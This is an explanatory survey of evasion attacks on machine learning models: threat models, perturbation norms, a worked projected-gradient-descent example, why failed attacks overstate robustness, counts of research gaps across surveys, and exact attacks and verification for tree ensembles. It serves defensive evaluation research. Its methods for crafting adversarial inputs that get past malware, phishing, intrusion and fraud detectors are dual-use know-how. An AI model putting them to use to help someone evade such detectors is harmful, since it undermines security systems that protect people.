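# Research gaps and missing standard metrics in defending machine learning against evasion attacks

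## What an evasion attack is and how robustness is measured

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained machine learning model so that the model gives a wrong output, without altering the model or its training data. For example, a spammer might pad an advertisement with words from ordinary business mail so that a filter lets it through, or someone might put black and white stickers on a road sign so that a vision system misreads it. An adversarial example is an input produced by such an attack that the model gets wrong. Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs under attack, and defences against evasion are attempts to increase it.

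Poisoning is another way to make a model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes poisoning from evasion by when the attack happens. A poisoner inserts or alters training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters, during training, whereas an evader works on a finished model and controls only its inputs. Backdoor attacks need both kinds of access, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later presents that pattern to the deployed model. An evaluator can test for evasion with a finished model and a set of test inputs, but testing for data poisoning requires retraining the model on corrupted data.

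Much of the early research concerned spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that spammers had learned to fool filters by inserting "non-spam" words and by breaking up telltale words with punctuation. They modelled the contest as a game in which every change to a message brings the spammer some loss. The spammer looks for the set of changes that reverses the filter's decision with the least loss, and gives up if that loss exceeds the gain. They assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it. Many later surveys nevertheless date the field to 2014, when researchers were turning to neural networks that classify images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, Tekeste,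 Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) call this a widespread misconception and note that most of the research since 2014 has been on computer vision.

### The threat model

A robustness result holds for a particular attacker, so an evaluation has to start by describing that attacker in what researchers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

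In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give any wrong answer, such as labeling a picture of a cat as a dog, a frog or a truck. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one. In some applications, only one direction of error is useful to the attacker. A malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for the reverse.

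An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and architecture, and usually the details of any defence. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may be a full set of confidence scores or a bare label. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the parameters builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. White-box testing is the most common kind because, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. Carlini and colleagues, drawing on cryptography, argue that an evaluation should assume the attacker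 knows the system's design, because a defender cannot count on keeping it secret. The defender may still hold back secrets that are easy to replace and hard to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input.

The attacker's capability is what they may change and by how much. Without a limit, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck. Image researchers therefore allow only small changes, which they assume leave the true class unchanged. The largest change allowed is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Limiting the size of changes does not suit every kind of data, because an attacker can change a malicious program a great deal and it may still do its damage.

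*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, rules out directly comparing success rates obtained under different threat models, because they measure different things.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let f be the model, x an input, y its correct label and δ (delta) the change that the attacker adds. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the output is: low when the model is confident and right, high when it is confident and wrong. A white-box, untargeted attacker then wants to

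maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which expresses the size of a change as one number. The literature mostly uses three norms. If an attacker turns the input (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) into (0.53, 0.20, 0.76), the change is (0.03, 0, −0.04).

- The L0 norm counts how many numbers changed, here 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, here √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
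- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 0.04.

A value of ε can be interpreted only if the norm is known. An L-infinity budget of 0.04 lets the attacker change every number in the input by up to 0.04. For an input of three numbers, such a change can have an L2 length of about 0.07. This difference grows with the size of the input. A common L-infinity budget for small colour images is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A 32-by-32 colour image holds 3,072 numbers, so a change within that budget can have an L2 length of about 1.74, which is about 55 times ε.

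Norm budgets are convenient, but Carlini and colleagues admit that they match real threats poorly. They defend using them on the grounds that the budget is at least precise, and that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. A model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against a realistic attacker.

Random testing will not find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials: a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attack searches for the fault deliberately, and for models with usable gradients the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of numbers, one for each input number, whose signs show which way to move each of them to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and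 colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of the L-infinity version as

new x = Π(x + α · sign(gradient)).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection: any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. (The method climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.)

Suppose a toy model computes a score s = −3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.15 and answers correctly when s is above zero, with the loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ). For the input (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), the score is 0.15, so the model is correct. The gradient of the loss is about (1.39, −0.46, −0.93), with signs (+, −, −). With step size α = 0.02 and budget ε = 0.03, the first step gives (0.52, 0.18, 0.78). Every value is within 0.03 of where it started, so the projection changes nothing. The score falls to 0.03, and the model is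 still correct. A second step would give (0.54, 0.16, 0.76), but all three values exceed the budget, so the projection moves them back to (0.53, 0.17, 0.77). The score there is −0.03 and the model is wrong, but an evaluator who had stopped after the first step would have recorded this input as robust.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that requires less computation, takes a single step of size ε. Attacks in practice take more steps, often from several random starting points within the perturbation budget.

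Adversarial training turns the same search into a defence. It chooses the model's parameters θ (theta) to minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

In practice, the trainer runs an attack such as PGD on each batch of examples and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

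Adversarial training can delay or prevent failure under attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records the step at which each input first fails during a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.1. With ordinary training, most inputs failed right after the first update. With adversarial training at ε = 0.1, some failed early and others only after many steps, and with training at ε = 0.2, a large number did not fail at any step. Adversarial training also requires more computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The large image network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

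### The three basic scores

Most evaluations report some of the following.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack has done what it can within the budget.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal.

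Papers differ on which inputs count toward the attack success rate. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Under this definition, robust accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model classifies 873 of 1,000 images correctly, and 458 of these are still classified correctly after the attack. Its robust accuracy is 458 out of 1,000, or 45.8%. The attack caused errors on the other 415 of the 873 images, so its success rate is 47.5%.

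High clean accuracy does not show that a model is robust. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a standard image network had 94.78% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

All three scores are also averages, so they can hide regions where a model is weak. Jung and Szyller took training images near the boundary between two classes, gave them the wrong label and used adversarial training to fit a model to the altered data. The ordinary attack success rate was 36.82%. On the planted images that the model had learned to mislabel, a targeted attack with the same budget restored the original label in 91.10% of cases. The second figure doesn't estimate everyday risk, because these images were chosen to be fragile and their original labels were the true ones, but it does show how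 much worse than average a deliberately chosen set of inputs can be.

### Why a failed attack proves little

In principle, an input counts towards robust accuracy only if no change within the budget makes the model wrong. Evaluators cannot try every change, because even in a small image with 3,072 numbers, letting each number move by up to 8 brightness steps in either direction gives roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 candidate images. They instead run an attack and count the input as robust if the attack fails.

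The two outcomes carry very different weight. A successful attack settles the matter for that input, because the adversarial example is there for anyone to inspect. After a failed attack, as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) puts it, no adversarial example has been found yet, and whether a better search would find one remains open. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, as Salvatore and colleagues state explicitly. A stronger attack can only push the figure down towards the truth. (Certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the output, bounds the true value from below.)

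Mądry and colleagues' results for a single adversarially trained network show the size of the effect. They tested the network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness steps in every test.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
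| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 30 steps, white-box, with a different loss function | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The network, the images and the budget are the same in every row. A paper could have reported 86% robust accuracy if it had used only the weakest transfer attack, but about 46% with the strongest attack. More steps do not always make an attack stronger, since 20 steps with one loss function lowered accuracy slightly more than 30 with another.

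It is harder to tell how far the best measured figure lies above the true one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is evidence that a thorough search comes close to the true figure, but it covers only one family of attacks, and they conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical study of attacks on text models, recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure that produced them. Readers seem to need at least that much, because the figure depends on both the model and the search.

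*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used gradients to attack neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin). Its main test was the detection of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted occurrences of certain keywords in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing them tends to corrupt the file. The attack followed the gradient and projected the result back into the allowed region, much as projected gradient descent (PGD) does.

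They reported robustness as a curve rather than a single score. With the false alarm rate fixed at 0.5%, they plotted the share of malicious files the detector missed as the number of keywords the attacker could add grew from 0 to 50. The curve rises more slowly for a more secure detector. The linear support vector machine missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 added keywords. An attacker who did not know the trained model and built a substitute from 100 sample files did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge.

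The neural network at first appeared far more robust than the support vector machines because its gradient was close to zero for most malicious files, so the search stopped after a few steps with little progress. This was an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking. Biggio and colleagues then gave the search a direction by adding a term to the attack that pulled each file towards the typical contents of legitimate ones. With that term, the attack evaded the same kind of network much more often.

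## What surveys have counted

Biggio and colleagues attacked both neural networks and support vector machines in their 2013 study of PDF files. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) notes that early studies also covered decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which label an input by its most similar training examples), but that most current work concerns deep neural networks. Three groups of researchers have counted papers or attacks, which gives a more exact idea of where research is thin. They searched in different ways, and some apparent gaps come from how they searched.

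### Papers at four security conferences

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined papers from 2019 to 2021 at four leading security conferences: the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, the USENIX Security Symposium, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. From the 1,549 papers in the main proceedings, the team selected 131 candidates by taking the sessions on machine learning and scanning the titles and abstracts of all other papers. They kept the 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. The 43 they dropped included work on federated learning, in which many devices train one model together, and general analyses with no attack or defence of their own. Two authors independently read each paper and answered twelve questions about it, then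 compared their answers.

Of the 88 papers:

- 89% considered only deep learning, meaning neural networks. Ten papers tested another kind of model, such as a support vector machine or a decision tree, and two of those ten tested no neural network at all.
- 63% ran their experiments on images.
- 5% used data on malware, phishing or intrusion detection.
- 20% experimented on a real system. The others attacked models that the researchers had built themselves.
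- 72% focused on attacks and 28% on defences.

These figures cover more than evasion, since about half of the papers dealt mainly with poisoning, copying a model, or finding out whether a person's data was in the training set. Apruzzese and colleagues also published their answers for each paper, so readers can redo the count for evasion alone. Of the 46 papers they labelled as evasion, 39 (85%) tested only neural networks, so the imbalance hardly changes. The label is loose, since in at least one of the 46 the attacker tampers with the hardware that runs the model.

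The same recount casts doubt on the 5% figure for security data. The paper-by-paper answers list 12 of the 88 papers under malware, phishing or network traffic, which is 14%, still a small share for conferences devoted to security. Not all the network papers concern intrusion detection. One uses patterns in encrypted or anonymised traffic to work out which websites people visit. But malware and phishing alone account for seven papers, or 8%, which is still above 5%.

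The count is now dated. Over the three years it covers, the share of papers using images fell from over 75% to 50%, and audio, which researchers had neglected in 2019, became prominent in 2021. It also ends before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use, so readers can learn little from it about work on today's language models.

The preference for attacks seems to have lasted. Zhang (2026) found a similar imbalance in several subfields, including speech recognition, federated learning and large language models. Zhang argues that researchers routinely test attacks under favourable conditions, which makes threats look more severe than they are, and hold defences to a standard that few can meet. Part of the imbalance may come from how papers are labelled, though, because most of the attack papers that Apruzzese and colleagues read also discussed countermeasures.

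### Attacks on tabular data

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns and often mixes numbers with categories. Models that use it help score loans, detect fraud and diagnose patients. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on these models.

The reviewers searched four databases in February and March 2025 for papers containing the phrase "tabular data" together with "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example". The search returned 853 papers, of which 22 met their criteria. They found another 31 by following citations to and from those 22 and checking the top 100 results on Google Scholar. To qualify, a paper had to introduce a new attack. The reviewers excluded papers that mainly proposed a defence, and attacks that alter the original object (such as a web page) before software turns it into a row of numbers.

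The 53 papers contained 61 attacks by the reviewers' count. Of these, 58 target only classifiers. The other three can attack regression models, which predict a quantity such as a price. Even among classifiers the range is narrow, since 40 of the 53 papers considered only decisions between two classes. By the attacker's knowledge, 32 attacks are black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box. By goal, 38 are untargeted, 14 are targeted and 9 can be either. (With only two classes, the two goals amount to the same thing.)

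Some of the review's totals conflict. The text gives 19 attacks that use gradients, 23 that do not, 15 that train a second model to produce adversarial examples, and 6 hybrids, which add up to 63. The tables that list each attack contain 19, 21, 14 and 6, which add up to 60, and they include one fewer black-box attack than the text. These differences are too small to matter much.

A more important conflict is over how many attacks have public code. One passage gives 21 as the number with code, but another gives 21 as the number without it. The tables support the first version, as does *The Forgotten Domain*, a summary on Dyrmishi's website that puts the share with code at about one third. Around 40 attacks therefore have no public code, so anyone comparing a new attack with them has to rebuild them from a written description.

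Many of the attacks are also similar to one another. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks, 13 adapt attacks designed for images. Of the 14 that train a second model, 12 use a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce examples that another cannot distinguish from real ones. Most of those 12 concern cybersecurity, and many of the papers do not compare their attack with the others or even cite them.

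Dyrmishi and colleagues then checked each paper against eight practical considerations. They counted a consideration as addressed only if the paper's authors built it into the attack or tested it, not if they just mentioned it as future work.

| Consideration | What it means | Papers, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The attack makes the model err | 53 |
| Feasibility | Altered records obey the rules of the application | 44 |
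| Dataset suitability | The test data fit the threat | 30 |
| Defences | The attack faces a defended model | 19 |
| Efficiency | The authors consider time, queries or other costs | 18 |
| Transfer | Examples made for one model also fool another | 15 |
| Plausibility | An expert would find the altered record realistic | 11 |
| Preservation of meaning | The record's true class stays the same | 6 |

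The figure for feasibility includes papers that enforced only some kinds of constraint. Thirty-eight papers enforced the simplest kind, such as keeping an age within its normal range. Thirty-three kept features fixed when the attacker cannot change them, such as a date of birth, and 28 preserved relationships between features, such as a total debt that must equal the sum of its parts. Only 13 papers enforced all three kinds.

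The 19 papers counted under defences are attack papers that also tried their attack on a defended model, and 15 of them tried only one defence. The reviewers left out papers that mainly propose defences, so their count doesn't measure how much research exists on defending tabular models.

All 53 papers measured whether the attack worked, but they used different scores. Most reported attack success rate or robust accuracy. Six used an "evasion increase rate", which divides the model's accuracy on altered inputs by its accuracy on the originals, and three reported a mean probability of success. One study of credit scoring measured how much money the bank would lose, which is closer to what a bank cares about than the other scores. The papers also had no common measure of efficiency. Most that considered it reported running time, some counted queries to the model, and two reported both.

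Thirty-four papers used a norm to measure how much an attack changed the input, mostly because there was no standard alternative. Norms work poorly for tabular data. For example, changing someone's status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature, the smallest possible change under the L0 norm, but it may well justify refusing a loan.

The choice of datasets makes the papers even harder to compare. The 53 papers used 61 datasets, more than half of which appear in only one paper (the review gives the number as 32 in one passage and 34 in another). Only five datasets appear in more than four papers. According to the review's discussion, most experiments use a single dataset, but by its own count only 12 papers used one, while 22 used two and 19 used three to six. The lack of shared datasets seems to be a bigger problem than the number each paper uses.

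### Attacks of every kind, from 2010 onwards

A third count covers more research in less detail. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) describe a tool that estimates which attacks pose the greatest risk to a given system. To estimate how often each attack succeeds, they built a database of published results. They ran more than 200 queries on Google Scholar, kept papers published from 2010 onwards in selected conferences and journals, and used a language model to extract the details of each attack. When they checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8.

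Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in this database and cybersecurity for 21%. Research on vision rose sharply from 2017 and peaked in 2021. During those years there were about three times as many vision papers as cybersecurity papers and ten times as many as language papers.

The database also records what the attacker knows. White-box attacks make up 52% of all records and about 55% in vision and speech. Black-box attacks make up about 55% in language and cybersecurity and as much as 60% in networking. Shapira and colleagues suggest that researchers in vision and speech can get model architectures and datasets more easily.

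The tabular review also found more black-box than white-box attacks. Robustness figures from outside vision may therefore come more often from black-box tests, which are weaker. The evidence is indirect, because the database covers poisoning and privacy attacks as well as evasion. A paper can also contribute several records, one for each version of an attack in each domain, so the white-box and black-box percentages are shares of records, not of publications like the 56% and 21%.

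Images make up more than half of both the FRAME database and the security conference papers. The two teams searched in very different ways, so the dominance of images is fairly secure. The tenfold lead over language is less secure, because the list of accepted venues included five computer vision conferences but only one of the main language processing conferences, Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing. It omitted the largest conference in that field, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where some of the missing language papers may have appeared.

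### Which combinations have counts

Ideally, a survey would count every combination of data type, learning algorithm and attack strategy, but none of the three did. The following table combines two of the surveys by recounting the papers and attacks they list. The first four rows are counts of evasion papers at the four security conferences, and the last four are counts of attacks on tabular models. A question mark means that neither survey supports a count.

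| Data | Model under attack | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box, by queries | Black-box, by transfer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, phishing, network traffic | Neural networks only | ? | ? | ? | ? | 6 papers |
| Malware, phishing, network traffic | Other models, alone or as well | ? | ? | ? | ? | 5 papers |
| Images, text, audio and other data | Neural networks only | ? | ? | ? | ? | 33 papers |
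| Images, text, audio and other data | Other models, alone or as well | ? | ? | ? | ? | 2 papers |
| Tabular, general-purpose | ? | 17 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 23 attacks |
| Tabular, cybersecurity | ? | 4 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 25 attacks |
| Tabular, finance | ? | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 attacks |
| Tabular, other fields | ? | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 attacks |

One paper in the second row also used images. The upper and lower halves of the table overlap in subject because many malware and intrusion detectors work on tables of features, so the totals should not be added together.

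In the upper half, non-neural models appear in 5 of the 11 papers on security data but in only 2 of the 35 on other data. The overall figure of 89% comes largely from the many papers on images and similar data. However, these numbers are small and all come from four conferences.

The strategy columns in the upper half are blank because Apruzzese and colleagues recorded only the weakest attacker in each paper. A paper that tested both a white-box and a black-box attack appears in their list as black-box. They chose not to infer any trend from these answers, partly because the papers described their attackers unclearly.

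Dyrmishi and colleagues listed each attack's task, goal and method but not the kind of model it was tested on. *The Forgotten Domain* names decision trees and gradient-boosted models (large groups of small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) among the models that industry uses most and researchers neglect, but it gives no figures. A count of attacks by model type is probably the most important one missing, because without it readers cannot tell how many of the 61 attacks have been tried on the models that banks and insurers are likely to use.

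### What an empty cell means

A zero in such a table may be a gap that someone ought to fill, but a reader needs to rule out several other explanations first.

The simplest explanation is that the papers exist and the search failed to find them. The tabular review's search of four large databases found only 22 of its final 53 papers. The other 31 came from following citations and from Google Scholar. The phrase "tabular data" is a likely cause, because someone who writes about intrusion detection may never use it. The review dates the earliest attack on tabular data to 2018, but the PDF detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 worked on keyword counts, which fit naturally into rows and columns. The review cites that study as background and does not count it.

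Exclusion rules can also leave a cell empty by definition. The review excludes attacks that rewrite a phishing page until a detector accepts it, because they change the page before any features exist, even though the detector may well use tabular data. This rule keeps the review to one kind of attack, but its counts omit much of the research on phishing detectors that is closest to real attacks.

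The finance row contains no white-box attacks, but this may be a result of how papers were labeled. The reviewers sorted each paper by how its authors presented it, so a method tested on loan data but presented as general-purpose is counted in the first tabular row. Of the five most widely used datasets, one contains loans and another contains fraudulent payments, so some of the 17 general-purpose white-box attacks have probably been tested on financial data. A count by dataset would show whether they have.

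The attacker's knowledge is just as hard to label. Apruzzese and colleagues found that one paper used "grey-box" for an attacker who knows almost everything about the model except its training data, while another called a very similar attacker "white-box". A survey that copies each paper's terms would put these two attacks in different categories.

Some cells are empty for good reason. The FRAME database contains no physical attacks on language models, meaning attacks carried out on objects in the world rather than on digital data. Shapira and colleagues expected this, since text usually reaches a model as characters, without passing through a camera or microphone. Other combinations are technically possible but give nobody a reason to attack. Some cells are full even though it's hard to think of anyone who would carry out the attack. Several tabular studies, for example, tested their attacks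 on a 1936 dataset of iris flowers or on one about wine. Those tests may still be useful for illustrating a method.

A cell can also be empty because researchers lack access to the systems. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if outsiders cannot directly observe its outputs, as with a network monitor that silently alerts an administrator. None of the 88 papers attacked a real system of this type. The threat is plausible, since criminals face such systems every day. But confidentiality agreements usually protect these systems, and outside researchers can rarely get permission to experiment on them. More interest from researchers would fill this gap only if companies also opened their systems to them.

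Only six papers on tabular data tried to keep a record's true class unchanged. Even if that count is accurate, it may reflect disagreement rather than oversight. Some authors object to the requirement, arguing that an attack is a threat whenever a feasible change gets the attacker what they want, even if the change also alters the correct answer.

Black-box attacks on regression models are a better candidate for a real gap. All three regression attacks in the tabular review are white-box. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that regression may attract fewer attackers and that suitable datasets are scarce. The first suggestion is open to doubt, because customers have a reason to misreport their answers slightly when a model uses them to set an insurance premium. Since those customers see only the price, this is a black-box attack on a regression model. The review's search terms may have missed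 some relevant work, so this case too needs a search using the terms that insurers and economists use.

The importance of a real gap depends on what the missing work would be used for. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks that copy image classifiers, sorts papers by what the attacker knows and also finds many empty combinations. It argues, and the same applies to evasion, that attacks needing little knowledge are the greater practical danger, because they work even against a system that reveals almost nothing, while attacks that assume a lot of knowledge are more useful for testing a defence. The seven existing attacks in the finance row may therefore give a bank a fair idea of what an outsider could do to an undefended model, but they are much less useful to a bank that wants to know whether its defence would stop someone who has studied it.

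## Learning algorithms other than neural network classifiers

Most attacks and defences assume a neural network that sorts inputs into classes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a gradient that leads towards a wrong answer, and adversarial training runs such an attack repeatedly. Many other models have no useful gradient, so researchers need another way to search for adversarial examples. Some tasks also have no class label for an attacker to change, and testing them requires another definition of a successful attack.

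### Tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests to single features, such as whether an income is below some threshold, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's output. An ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many trees. The main types are gradient-boosted models and random forests, in which each tree learns from a random sample of the data.

Suppose a model consists of three trees with one question each.

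- T1 gives +2 if x₁ is at most 5, and otherwise −1.
- T2 gives +1 if x₂ is at most 3, and otherwise −2.
- T3 gives −1 if x₁ is at most 7, and otherwise −2.

The model adds the three outputs and accepts an input if the total is above zero. For the input (4, 1), the score is 2 + 1 − 1 = +2. Raising x₁ to 4.5 or 4.9 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Just past 5, T1 switches to its other leaf and the score drops to −1. The score of any tree ensemble is flat between thresholds and jumps at them.

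The thresholds divide the inputs into a finite number of regions, each with a constant score. The distances below are the L-infinity changes needed to reach each region from (4, 1), leaving out the tiny step past a threshold.

| Region | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ at most 5, x₂ at most 3 | +2 | 0 |
| x₁ between 5 and 7, x₂ at most 3 | −1 | 1 |
| x₁ at most 5, x₂ above 3 | −1 | 2 |
| x₁ between 5 and 7, x₂ above 3 | −4 | 2 |
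| x₁ above 7, x₂ at most 3 | −2 | 3 |
| x₁ above 7, x₂ above 3 | −5 | 3 |

The nearest adversarial example is therefore at distance 1. Three trees with two leaves each give eight combinations of leaves, but two are impossible because x₁ cannot be both at most 5 and above 7.

Real ensembles have far too many regions to list. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the search is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They turned it into a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers, and for which good commercial solvers exist. In the example, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be 1 if the answer to the question in T1, T2 or T3 is yes, and 0 if it is no. The program is then to minimise b subject to

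- p₁ ≤ p₃
- 3p₁ + 3p₂ + p₃ − 5 ≤ 0
- 3 − p₁ − 2p₃ ≤ b
- 2 − 2p₂ ≤ b.

The first line keeps the answers consistent, since any x₁ that is at most 5 is also at most 7. The second line requires a score of zero or less. The left sides of the last two lines are the changes needed in x₁ and x₂, so b is the larger of the two. The solver returns p₁ = 0, p₂ = p₃ = 1 and b = 1, which is the second row of the table. For deeper trees, Kantchelian and colleagues add a variable for each leaf and require exactly one active leaf per tree. If the solver finds that the constraints have no solution, no adversarial example exists. For that reason, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls this method the strongest white-box attack on trees.

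Kantchelian and colleagues used it to compare models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. For 100 images that every model classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change that would make each model wrong. They measured change with the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms and with the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Boosted trees and a random forest had error rates of 0.25% or less on unaltered images but were the easiest to fool under all four norms. A support vector machine with a curved boundary appeared the hardest to fool. The solver gave exact distances for the tree models, but the team could not use it on that support vector machine or on the neural network. For those two models they relied on gradient and coordinate searches, which may have missed the nearest adversarial example, so both may be less robust than they appear.

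They also tried to harden the boosted trees by adding altered copies of the training images, each with up to 28 of its 784 pixels changed, before growing each new tree. An attacker then had to change more pixels to fool the model than to fool the support vector machine. But under the other three norms, the hardened model was easier to fool than the original. The solver had not finished with the hardened model after a day, so the team reported the best adversarial example found within an hour. The reported increase in the number of pixels an attacker must change is therefore an upper bound.

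#### Faster verification

Often an evaluator only needs to know whether any adversarial example exists within a given budget. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, answer this question without a solver. They discard every leaf that no input within the budget can reach, then record which pairs of leaves from different trees a single input could reach. Checking pairs is enough because each leaf covers a box-shaped region, and boxes that all overlap in pairs share a common region. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) calls a set of compatible leaves, one from each tree, an output configuration. If every output configuration scores above zero, an accepted input is certified as robust.

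In the example, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can reach only the original three leaves, so the score cannot fall below +2. Raising the budget to 1.5 makes the other leaf of T1 reachable too, and the lowest possible score drops to −1.

Checking every configuration still takes too long for a large ensemble, so Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups, solve each group exactly and add up the groups' lowest scores. If the worst leaves of two groups are incompatible, the total is lower than any real input could produce. The method can therefore fail to certify a robust input, but it never certifies a vulnerable one.

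They tested it on ordinary boosted trees for nine datasets. The distance it guaranteed averaged 66% to 100% of the exact minimum, depending on the dataset. For a particle physics dataset, the average time per input fell from 68 minutes to 1.3 seconds. The same experiments show that an ordinary attack can greatly overestimate the minimum distance. On a web spam dataset, a black-box attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.027, about 35 times the exact minimum of 0.00076.

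Defenders can also build models that are easier to verify. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) restricts the form of the ensemble during training and reports that verification is then about 10 to more than 400 times faster than with general tools, with the largest gain for ensembles of 125 trees.

#### How researchers test trees in practice

Although exact methods have existed for a decade, some researchers still test trees only with general black-box attacks. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) ran three such attacks on random forests and on XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. They used a phishing website dataset and UNSW-NB15, a network intrusion dataset, and scored each model by its average accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

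| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Intrusion | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Intrusion | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |

ZOO estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the output changes. Where the score is flat, these small changes usually have no effect on it, so XGBoost appears almost perfectly robust on the phishing data. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 left the score unchanged. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, so it does not need a gradient. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels.

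These were single runs on 300 test records (120 for HopSkipJump), and the attacks had unequal numbers of queries. That could affect the smaller differences, but probably not the gap between 0.98 and 0.36. Rajhans and Khawarev did not run an exact attack, so the true figure may be even lower.

Some defences exist for trees. One method trains boosted trees to choose splits by their worst case when inputs can change within a set budget. Chen and colleagues verified such trees on handwritten digits and found that the average exact distance rose from 0.011 to 0.264. Rajhans and Khawarev added Square Attack examples to the training data. On the phishing data, this raised XGBoost's score against that attack from 0.372 to 0.755 but lowered the random forest's from 0.769 to 0.720.

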